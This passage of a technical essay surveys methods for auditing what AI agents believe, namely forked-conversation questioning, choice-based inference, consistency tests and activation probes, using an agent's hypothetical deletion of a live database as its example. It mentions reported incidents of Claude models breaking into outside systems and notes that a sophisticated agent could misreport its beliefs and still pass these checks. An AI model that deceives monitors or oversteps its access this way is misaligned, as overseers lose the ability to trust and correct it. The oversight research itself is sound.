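Song and Cai distinguish procedural facts, which change mainly because of what the agent does, from spatial facts, which change without its involvement, as when someone moves an object or blocks a route. If the agent loads a tool or completes a subgoal, its own history contains the evidence. But if it looked in a drawer ten steps ago and someone has since emptied the drawer, nothing in its history shows the change.

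The same division applies to non-spatial tasks, such as managing a server. The agent's log shows whether it has made a backup, so software can check the agent's record against the log. But a colleague may since have pointed the shop at a different database, which the log would not show. The only way to find out is to check the current configuration. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to facts of this kind, because the agent has seen nothing that would lower it.

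The two kinds of fact also differ in how much warning a monitor gets before the agent's actions start to fail. In the spatial worlds, the table as a whole became inaccurate before actions started to fail in 49% of runs, and actions started to fail first in only 1.3%. In ToolDAGWorld the two orders were about equally common, since a single wrong entry about a required tool can make the next command fail. A monitor that waits for the whole table to become inaccurate would often be too late there.

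### Choosing among five assumptions

An engineer with time for only two checks can rank assumptions by the chance that each is wrong multiplied by the damage if it is. Suppose the agent plans to delete orders-tmp and some old logs, then start the test run. The figures below are invented and give the damage in hours of work.

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
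| orders-tmp is a test copy | 5% | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| The command deletes only orders-tmp | 1% | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Nobody needs the old logs | 20% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| The deletions will free enough space | 30% | 1 hour | 0.3 hours |
| The test run has to start today | 40% | 0.5 hours | 0.2 hours |

If a check always finds the error, the first two checks remove 30 of the 32.5 hours of expected loss. Checking the two most doubtful assumptions instead would remove half an hour. A check is worth making only if it takes less time than it is expected to save, so the engineer shouldn't spend an hour working out whether the deletions will free enough space.

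The ranking depends on where the probabilities come from. If the agent is overconfident and puts the chance that orders-tmp is live at 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 0.4 hours, the assumption drops to third place, and nobody checks it. Overconfidence affects Song and Cai's score less because the score adds its terms instead of multiplying them. A fact scores at least 2 if no other fact is more important and the next action directly depends on it, so it passes the threshold of 1.5 even if the agent reports no doubt. A ranking that multiplies its terms is safer if the chance of error comes from past incidents, or if every irreversible action has a minimum chance of error that the agent's confidence can't lower.

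Assumptions can also depend on one another. If someone has confirmed that a recent backup of orders-tmp can be restored, recovering from the deletion of the live database might take four hours instead of 400. Checking the backup first could then be better than checking the name.

### Questioning a copy of the conversation

A record has to be set up before the run. If there wasn't one, an investigator can copy the conversation up to some step, add a question that the original run never received, and let the model answer. Anthropic used this method in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. It inserted the question as if a person had interrupted the agent at that point.

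The best place to cut the transcript is usually after the agent's last reasoning and before the harmful command. The copy needs the agent's full context but no tools, because a copy that can open the configuration file will report what it has just learned. The investigator puts each question to a fresh copy so that one question can't influence the answer to the next, and samples many answers because they may vary. Repeating the process at earlier steps shows roughly where the answer changed.

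Agent software now offers a simple form of this during a live run. Claude Code's `/btw` command answers a question using the whole conversation so far but no tools, while the main task continues. Neither the question nor the answer enters the conversation's history. OpenClaw's *BTW side questions* describes a similar command in another agent program. That command takes a snapshot of the session and runs the question separately. Claude Code's version doesn't allow follow-up questions, but a single answer is enough for an engineer who wants to know which database the agent thinks is live. An investigator who needs fifty answers at each of ten steps will have to script the process.

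The agent's answers should be checked against ground truth, taking into account what the agent could have known. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, built a quiz of 1,967 questions about 30 text-game environments. Agents first carried out tasks, then answered questions about where things were, how rooms connected and what was locked. If an agent had never visited a room or tried a door, software marked the related question as unanswerable for that agent, which distinguished agents that misread the evidence from those that never looked for it.

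GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but answered only 50% of the quiz questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, completed 34% of the tasks and answered 59% of the questions correctly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that explores less gets more questions whose correct answer is that it can't know. Still, finishing a task doesn't show that an agent understands its surroundings. GPT-5.1 did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, with 36% correct. Whether a database is live is a similar fact, because the agent usually has to check.

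### Where asking falls short

Self-reported uncertainty misses errors that the agent is sure about. In Song and Cai's logs, 92.4% of the 22,317 entries that the agent held with at least 70% confidence were wrong, so its confidence was almost no reason to skip a check. They also point out that if most wrong entries are confident ones, a policy that checks only doubtful entries must miss most of the errors. The 92.4% figure doesn't measure what share of the wrong entries were confident. For example, if 46 of 50 confident entries and all 50 doubtful ones are wrong, 92% of the confident entries are wrong, but only 46 of the 96 errors are confident. A newer model's confidence may be more reliable, and whether its stated probabilities match its choices needs a separate test.

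The answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Anthropic found that Claude's did, and that Claude admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note. An investigator can reduce the problem by fixing several wordings in advance and reporting the results for all of them. "Which database does the shop write to?" reveals less of what the investigator suspects than "Is orders-tmp the production database?", and the investigator should also ask any yes-or-no question in its opposite form. If the answers still disagree, the model has no stable answer in that context, and the same may be true of the original agent.

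Even if 45 of 50 copies say that orders-tmp is a test copy, the question itself may have created that belief. One control is to ask about something the log gives no evidence on, such as whether orders-tmp is encrypted, and allow "I can't tell" as an answer. Copies that also answer this question confidently are probably making up their answers. Another control is to ask the original question to copies that stop before the agent listed the databases, so that they learn the name only from the question. If they give the same answer, the name alone is enough to produce it.

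Neither control proves that the agent had the belief when it acted. Filling in a form during a live run can also change what the agent believes. For example, a field for the shop's database may prompt the agent to open the configuration file. That is often welcome, but it makes the run poor evidence of what the agent would have believed without the form.

The hardest limitation is that someone has to think of the question. Singh and colleagues had people choose the categories in their agent's record, and they leave finding new ones automatically to future work. The model can partly solve this by suggesting the questions. *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes four copies of the conversation each time the agent finishes reasoning. In one copy, the model lists assumptions that the agent has not verified, for example that a project uses a certain testing tool when nobody has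 checked its configuration. In the others, it recalls earlier constraints, prepares next steps and suggests alternatives.

The notes go back to the main agent with the output of its current command, so they arrive too late to prevent that command. An investigator would keep the notes out of the run and check each listed assumption against the environment. Sun and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks and found that success rose significantly in two of the nine combinations. All four copies contributed to that result, so it doesn't show how often the list of assumptions included the false one. For orders-tmp, a copy might list "assumed the database is disposable", which would reveal the belief, or it might list five harmless assumptions and omit that one.

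## Inferring beliefs from what an agent chooses

Asking an agent about the orders-tmp database can create the belief that the investigator is looking for. Observing the agent's choices is less likely to do so, because the agent can make a decision about a database without the question of whether it is live coming up. The investigator can also infer from a choice how sure the agent was, if they know what the agent stood to gain and lose.

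Suppose the agent can either delete orders-tmp at once or ask the engineer first, with these invented payoffs:

| Choice | If orders-tmp is a test copy | If orders-tmp is live |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 10 | −100 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 |

Let *p* be the agent's probability that orders-tmp is a test copy. Deleting it has an expected value of 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 8 only if *p* is above 108/110, or about 98%. If the agent has these values and picks the option with the higher expected value, then deleting without asking shows that it was at least 98% sure.

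Now suppose the agent cares much less about the orders, so that it counts deleting a live database as a loss of only 10. The expected value of deleting becomes 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), and being 90% sure is enough for the agent to delete. An agent that is 95% sure would ask under the first set of values and delete under the second. Nobody can tell from the deletion alone whether the agent is careful and nearly certain, or careless and sees a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the shop's orders. A clear label would stop either agent this time, but the careless one would go on taking one-in-twenty risks with other databases.

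### Varying the payoffs

In terms of odds, the agent should delete the database when the odds that it is a test copy are better than (*L* + 8)/2 to 1, where *L* is the loss from deleting a live one. That threshold is 9 to 1 for a loss of 10, 54 to 1 for a loss of 100 and 254 to 1 for a loss of 500. The investigator can re-run the agent from just before the deletion, changing only the loss the engineer says a mistake would cause. If the agent deletes at 100 but asks at 500, the odds it assigns to a test copy are between 54 and 254 to 1, or a probability between 98.2% and 99.6%.

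This works only if the agent gives the harm the weight the investigator intended. An agent that holds odds of 52 to 1 and gives the harm half its stated weight chooses the same way at every value of *L* as one that holds odds of 100 to 1 and gives it full weight. The investigator can measure the weight with a second series of runs that fixes the probability instead. The engineer tells the agent that a script has picked one database at random from a hundred, and says how many of the hundred are live. With a stated loss of 100, an agent that gives the harm full weight should start asking once two of them are live. If it keeps deleting until about ten are live, it is acting as though the loss were 10, and its deletion of orders-tmp shows only that it was more than 90% sure the database wasn't live.

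*General agents contain world models* (2025) describes the same relation for whole plans. Deriving an agent's actions, its goal or its world model (a representation of how the environment works) requires the other two. Planning derives the actions, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal, and the paper's own method derives the world model. Okcu and colleagues got their second input by reading beliefs from the model's activations. They inferred values from moves, and could then calculate how much an agent loses by not following its own belief.

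Even the best design relies on an assumption about the agent's values. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume that values depend only on the action and the true state of the world. They point out that values that could also depend on the evidence itself could explain any behaviour, with no belief required. For example, an agent might delete things with "tmp" in their names just because it prefers to.

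### Agents that ignore the stakes

Some models hardly react when the payoffs change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *λ* points, a penalty stated in the prompt. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's confidence is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

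As the penalty rose from 0 to 100, the models went on answering almost everything, and their stated confidence barely moved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more. Its reported confidence justified only 26% of its choices. Its average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, was −0.54, but would have been −0.09 if software had applied the formula to its reported confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

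Wang and colleagues conclude that the models know they may be wrong but fail to act on it. They also concede that a model's decisions might fit its internal probability better than its stated one. A third possibility is that the models never cared about the penalty, since nobody enforces it and training may have rewarded answering. Most of the ten models were small or are now well behind the strongest ones, so the size of the effect may be different in current agents.

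An agent that deletes orders-tmp whatever the stated loss may be extremely sure, or it may ignore losses, so a flat response alone doesn't show certainty. The runs with a known probability separate these cases. If the agent still deletes when it knows that half of the hundred databases are live, it is not weighing the stakes, and an investigator can infer little about its beliefs from its choices.

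### One number behind sixteen answers

A single decision gives one inequality. Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen responses about each uncertain fact and tested whether one number could account for them all. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In kidney disease screening, the model sees a patient's profile from a US national health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
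- In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, the model sees the transcript of a game between language models, and the unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- In scientific forecasting, the model sees the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

In three of the sixteen prompts, the model states how likely the fact is, once as a number, once on a five-point verbal scale and once by choosing among five ranges. In the other thirteen, it makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen a patient. One of these thirteen doesn't specify the stakes, and the other twelve present them in three framings, each with four levels. For example, the model may be told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%, told that missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered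 a bet that wins 9 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected value would use the same cut-off in all three framings. For a ratio of *r* to 1, the cut-off is 1/(*r* + 1), so ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19 give cut-offs of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that for each case the model has a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. Given *z*, the sixteen responses are independent of one another, so anything they have in common must come through *z*. The chance of a "yes" to decision *j* follows

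logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0,

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The parameter *α* sets how readily the model says yes, and *β* sets how sharply its answer depends on its belief. The two answers are equally likely when logit(*z*) = −*α*/*β*, which is the model's effective cut-off. With *α* = 2.2 and *β* = 1, for instance, the cut-off is about 10%, and the model would screen a patient with *z* = 20% about 69% of the time. With *α* = 8.8 and *β* = 4, the cut-off is the same, but the model would screen that patient 96% of the time.

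The model's stated number follows a Beta distribution with parameters *zφ* and (1 − *z*)*φ*, so its average is *z*, and a larger *φ* means less scatter. This ties *z* to the scale of probabilities. Answers on the verbal scale and the five ranges follow a formula like the one for decisions, but with several cut-offs instead of one.

The formulas are deliberately restricted so that every response moves steadily in one direction as *z* rises. If they were flexible enough, a single number could encode any pattern of sixteen responses, and a good fit would mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers and another with more flexible curves, and neither predicted noticeably better.

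They fitted the parameters separately for each of nine models in each domain. They used about 64% of the cases for fitting, 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and the remaining 20% for testing. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. The main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, which is 50% for random guessing.

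For highly capable models, concordance was between 80% and 95%, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Weaker models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose gradually and noisily with *z*, whereas the strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of *z*. The strongest models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder tested the formulas on a framing or domain left out of the fitting. An investigator could therefore plausibly use harmless cases to learn how a strong model turns beliefs into decisions, then use that to interpret its decisions about databases.

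Inferring a belief from only one of the three framings can be misleading. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision with stated costs, so judging by bets alone would make them seem less sure than they were. Their answers still varied with a shared number, so they had something like a belief, but how they acted on it depended on the framing. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of Smolin and Wilder's three example models.

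In the best models, estimating *z* from the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other available responses gave together. In weak models, the stated probability was much less informative. With a strong agent, a single well-chosen question about orders-tmp may therefore be nearly as informative about its decisions as a long series of bets.

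Applying the method to an accident takes more than sixteen prompts, because fitting the formulas requires many cases. The investigator would have to build a few hundred databases with varied names, sizes and settings and give the agent the same prompts for each. For orders-tmp itself, the investigator should use copies of the conversation that include the agent's original reasoning, because Smolin and Wilder's predictions were generally better when the evidence and the decisions came from the same stretch of reasoning than from different ones.

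### When words and choices disagree

If a strong model's stated probabilities normally fit its decisions, a mismatch is worth investigating. Suppose the agent says there is a 60% chance that orders-tmp is a test copy, but deletes it even though the stakes call for 98% confidence. The agent may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated, cared less about the orders than the investigator supposed, or failed to use what it believed.

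Slightly older models often bet against their stated beliefs. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 40% should bet that the event will happen. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT-4o models bet against theirs in most cases.

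Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since Pal and colleagues counted only the direction of the bets, and most of the models could bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin. Changing their minds on seeing the market's probability wouldn't explain it either, because moving part of the way from 60% towards the market's 40% still favours the same side, and moving all the way leaves no reason to bet. The directions of the models' bets also correlated at about 85% to 90% between two different betting goals, so something other than their stated probabilities was consistently guiding their choices.

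Yamin and colleagues' test can detect such a hidden influence without assuming how much the agent values each outcome. If an agent's stated belief includes everything it knows about a fact, its action should add no information about that fact. For example, an agent might rate each of a hundred databases 90% likely to be a test copy, and ninety of them are. It deletes fifty, all test copies, and spares fifty, ten of which are live. Its ratings are accurate on average, but its choices separate test copies from live databases better than its ratings do, so it has information that it did not state.

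They applied this to four medical diagnosis tasks with four models, asking in separate conversations for the probability of the condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. In all sixteen combinations of task and model, the decision carried information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability lacked, though usually not much. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% or 6% for the two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1. For one of the GPT-5 versions and for DeepSeek-R1, the average is also compatible with no reduction. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check on their inferred *z* and found little unexplained information in highly capable models.

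Yamin and colleagues' second test checks whether the agent's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. The choices clearly did so in nine of the sixteen combinations. Results for six others were compatible with no steady increase, and Llama 4 Scout's decisions about feverish children went against the pattern. An investigator needs both tests because an agent could pass the first and fail this one, for example by stating random numbers and acting at random.

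### Why agreement does not make a belief true

An agent that says the database orders-tmp is 99% likely to be a test copy and then deletes it has acted consistently with its stated belief, even if the database is live and the belief is false. A monitor that raises an alarm only when words and actions diverge would miss this deletion. An investigator should also expect words and actions to agree when an agent acts on an unstated false belief and is then asked about it.

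The statistical methods have the same limitation. Smolin and Wilder fit their formulas to the model's responses without using the true answers, so a model that made the same mistake in all sixteen responses would look as coherent as one that was right. Yamin and colleagues' first test does use the truth, but an agent can pass it if its stated beliefs and its actions share the same error. If an agent rates a thousand databases 99% likely to be test copies and deletes every one, it passes even if half of them were live, because its actions give no information about the databases beyond its ratings. Yamin and colleagues compare passing their tests to failing to disprove the stated belief, and note that a sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting its beliefs on purpose.

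An agent's words and actions can also agree for a reason that has little to do with the facts. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) recorded models' confidence in their answers separately from their later choice to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Reported confidence was more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was correct. An agent that reports 99% confidence before deleting a database may therefore be partly expressing its readiness to delete. If so, the deletion is only weak confirmation of what it believed about the database.

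### Correct output from an incoherent map

An agent's picture of its whole environment, and not just its belief about one fact, can be wrong in ways that don't show in its normal output. The best-known demonstration, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), used models far smaller than today's agents. Vafa, Chen and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and turned these into lists of directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next direction.

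The model trained on shortest routes appeared to have learned the map, but it often failed when forced off course. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. A probe could recover the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. A model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

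Testing one step at a time misses such problems because many different states allow the same next step. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a 1,000-row version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same onward routes, and on this test the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1. If two routes reach different places, some onward routes should be allowed after one but not the other, and the model found only 20% of these.

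The first comparison adapts easily to an agent. One copy of the agent learns that the shop writes to orders-tmp from the configuration file, and another learns it from a colleague's message. Both then get the same requests to delete, back up or encrypt databases. If only one copy protects orders-tmp, the agent may not be connecting the two pieces of evidence to the same fact, or it may trust the file more than the colleague.

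In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a model learns a new task rather than the output it already produces. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it on a limited number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its force predictions on other orbits. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some left out distance. For a comparison model given the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

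The same study suggests what models may learn instead. When models trained on the board game Othello had to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board still had the same legal moves as the real one. The models tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. An agent that practised only on disposable databases could pick up a habit of deletion in a similar way. The method requires the investigator to name a world model to test for. If the model fails the test, the investigator learns that it doesn't rely on that world model, but not what it relies on instead.

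In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the 2025 model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. When the researchers gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise to its training examples, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. It developed internal representations of Newtonian forces when they also limited it to the most recent positions. Models that predict accurately can therefore represent the same world quite differently, depending on design and training choices that their ordinary output doesn't reveal.

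Good performance on a wide range of goals is better evidence that an agent has an accurate picture of its environment than good performance on a narrow range. *General agents contain world models* proves that an approximate world model can be extracted from the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent, with an error that shrinks as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. This fits the taxi results, where the model that had practised only shortest routes failed once it had to do something slightly different. It is also a reason to use backups and migrations, as well as clean-ups, to test what an agent believes orders-tmp is.

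## Reading a belief from activations with a trained probe

Unlike inferring a belief from an agent's choices, using a probe doesn't require knowing what the agent values. An investigator can also use a probe to examine the moment just before a deletion without asking the agent anything. Probes do require access to the model's activations, so outsiders can usually use them only on models with public weights.

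### Building a probe

The investigator first chooses a proposition that is clearly true or false in each case, such as "this database is live". A probe covers only the proposition it was trained on, so a situation with several parts needs several probes. Okcu and colleagues, for example, trained separate probes for an agent's position, whether it held a key, and the state of a door.

The investigator next collects labelled cases. For the database probe, they might set up 1,000 servers with varied databases, start the agent on a task on each server, and label each database from the server's configuration.

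The model computes activations at every layer for every token, so the investigator must choose which layer and token to probe. Sobotka and colleagues, who probed models playing games, used the last token of the prompt, because information has to be in the activations there to affect the model's next move. They tried several layers and kept the one that worked best. For a deletion, the equivalent token is the last one before the command. After the agent has written the command, a probe could score well just by detecting that the agent is deleting something.

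If **h** is the list of activations at the chosen place, a linear probe's estimate that the database is live is

*p* = *σ*(**w** · **h** + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight in **w**, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* that the database is live. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to minimize the average penalty and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. The penalty is −ln *p* for a live database and −ln(1 − *p*) for a test copy, so the penalty for a live database is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 2.3 when *p* is 10%.

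Finally, the investigator tests the probe on cases it has not seen. This is essential because a large model has thousands of activations at each layer. With 8,000 activations and only 1,000 cases, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random. Sobotka and colleagues trained on 65% of their matrix games, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and kept 20% for the final test. The test databases should also have new names and come from new servers, or the probe may succeed by recognising names and servers from training.

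### Othello-GPT

The best-known early demonstration of this method used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games. The model received each game only as a list of squares, with no board and no rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without the quarter of possible games that start with one particular opening move still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

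They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, only slightly fewer than they did on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got as few as 1.7% wrong. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

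A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to read whether a square was black, white or empty. Othello-GPT instead represents a disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". To convert "mine" into "black", a probe has to reverse its answer after every move, which a single weighted sum can't do.

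An investigator could make the same mistake with an agent. The model's activations might encode whether the current task permits deleting a database, but not whether the database is live. A linear probe for "live" could then fail even though the model represents the facts correctly.

Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's moves by adding a probe's direction to its activations. But in the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. So the activations can contain the whole board even when the model didn't use it to choose its move. This may help explain why Vafa and colleagues found that some Othello models reconstructed boards poorly when trained to do so as a new task.

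*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested a wider range of language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board. However, all of these models receive the complete list of moves, so the true board never differs from the one they have reason to expect. An agent often sees only part of its environment, and what it sees can be misleading.

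### A probe for "this database is live"

Suppose that 950 of the investigator's 1,000 databases have accurate names, with "tmp" or "test" appearing only in the names of test copies, and the other 50 have misleading names. A probe that detects only the type of name scores 95%. It classifies orders-tmp as a test copy, as would a probe that detects the agent's belief. The overall score doesn't show which of the two probes the investigator has built.

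Labelling more databases by their true state doesn't solve this, because the activations depend only on the model and the text it has read. If the agent has read nothing about a database except the name orders-tmp, its activations are the same whether the database is live or a test copy, so a probe gives the same answer in both cases. At best, training teaches the probe how often databases with such names are live. If that is 3% of the time, the probe will output about 3%, however sure the agent is.

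A probe can make a different error if the truth appears somewhere in the agent's text. Suppose the agent opened the configuration file 200 steps ago, overlooked the line about orders-tmp, and now treats the database as a test copy. Its activations may still carry information from that line. A probe trained to predict the truth will use any information that helps, so its output may indicate that the database is live. An investigator who mistook this output for the agent's belief would conclude that the agent had knowingly destroyed the shop's orders.

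To read a false belief, the investigator needs cases in which misleading evidence gives the agent reason to believe something false. The table gives four examples.

| What the agent has read | Actual state | What it has reason to think |
|---|---|---|
| The name orders-live, and settings that show the shop using it | Live | Live |
| The name orders-tmp, and settings that show the shop using it | Live | Live |
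| The name orders-17, settings that show the shop using it, and a later message wrongly saying that the shop has moved to orders-18 | Live | Not live |
| The name orders-17, settings that show it is a test copy, and a later message wrongly saying that the shop now uses it | Test copy | Live |

A probe that detects names will get orders-tmp wrong here, because the settings have corrected the false impression the name gives. A probe that detects the contents of the settings file will be wrong when a later message misleads the agent. If a probe reads the agent's belief, its output should change when the agent receives and believes the message.

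The investigator can't assume that the agent believes the mistaken message. The agent may trust the message in some runs and the settings in others, so the investigator should check by giving copies of each run several tasks, such as choosing which databases to back up or encrypt. Suppose the agent believes the message in 80 of 100 runs. A good probe should output "not live" in most of those 80 and "live" in most of the other 20. A probe that only detects the message can't distinguish the two groups, because every run contains the message.

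The tasks should also include other cases in which the agent's action is not a reliable sign of its belief. For example, an engineer might ask the agent to delete a live database after moving all its data elsewhere. The probe should still classify the agent as believing that the database is live. If it labels the belief as "test copy", it is probably detecting the planned deletion.

Keeping one kind of misleading evidence out of the probe's training data, then testing on that kind, helps. For example, a probe trained on cases with mistaken messages and tested on cases with misleading names can't succeed just by recognizing mistaken messages. If it passes, a reading of "test copy" shortly before the agent deletes orders-tmp is good evidence that the agent represented the database as a test copy. Showing that the representation caused the deletion would still require an intervention.

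### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task from its training labels, using little more from the model's activations than the identity of each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that was the same in every sentence. The model can't have represented these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

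They call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was almost as good at memorising meaningless labels as at the real task, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered that accuracy but made the probe much more selective, meaning that it did much better on the real task than on the meaningless labels. Dropout, a common way to prevent memorisation by switching off random parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

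*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas the control task always gives it the same label. The control may therefore be rather trivial and unlike language. A high selectivity score shows that the probe did more than memorise words, but it doesn't rule out every other shortcut.

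More recent studies use controls designed for the shortcut a probe seems likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

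The equivalent for orders-tmp is to shuffle the labels "live" and "test copy" among databases with the same kind of name. A probe that detects only the kind of name will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Sometimes no control can determine which of two things a probe is reading. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares probes for a model's belief about a hidden process with probes for its next-token predictions. In one of its processes, each can be calculated from the other with a linear formula, so a linear probe can read both equally well. The same would happen if an agent's belief that a database is disposable always accompanied a plan to delete it. A better probe wouldn't help, so the investigator would need new cases in which the belief and the plan don't occur together.

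### Models playing games with hidden information

Sobotka and colleagues provide one of the fullest recent comparisons of what probes recover, what models say and what they do. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all of which have public weights, on three games:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time and receive points that depend on both choices. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time, which the model has to infer.
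- In a larger version of Kuhn poker, three players bet for up to three rounds, each holding one secret card from a deck of 20.
- In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. They each give a one-word clue and try to identify the player who doesn't know it.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict five hidden facts from the model's activations just before it replied. The facts were the opponent's strategy, the matrix game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), an opponent's card, the secret word and who the chameleon was. The researchers also asked the model about these facts in words, which they call a verbal probe.

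The internal probes were more accurate for every fact except the secret word, for which the researchers had not trained a probe. They explain that the secret words, unlike the cards, have no order, and that predicting them directly would take a much more complex probe. Instead, they used a cruder method, comparing the model's activations with its internal representations of the candidate words.

To check that the probes weren't working out the answers themselves, the researchers trained a linear predictor on the raw facts stated in the prompt, such as past moves and payoffs. It came close to the internal probe on the opponent's strategy, because how often the opponent has played A is already a good estimate. On the Nash equilibrium and on which of two described types the opponent belonged to, the predictor did no better than chance, while the internal probe did much better. The model must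 have done some of the inference in those cases. An investigator can use the same check for orders-tmp by training a predictor on the database's name, size and settings.

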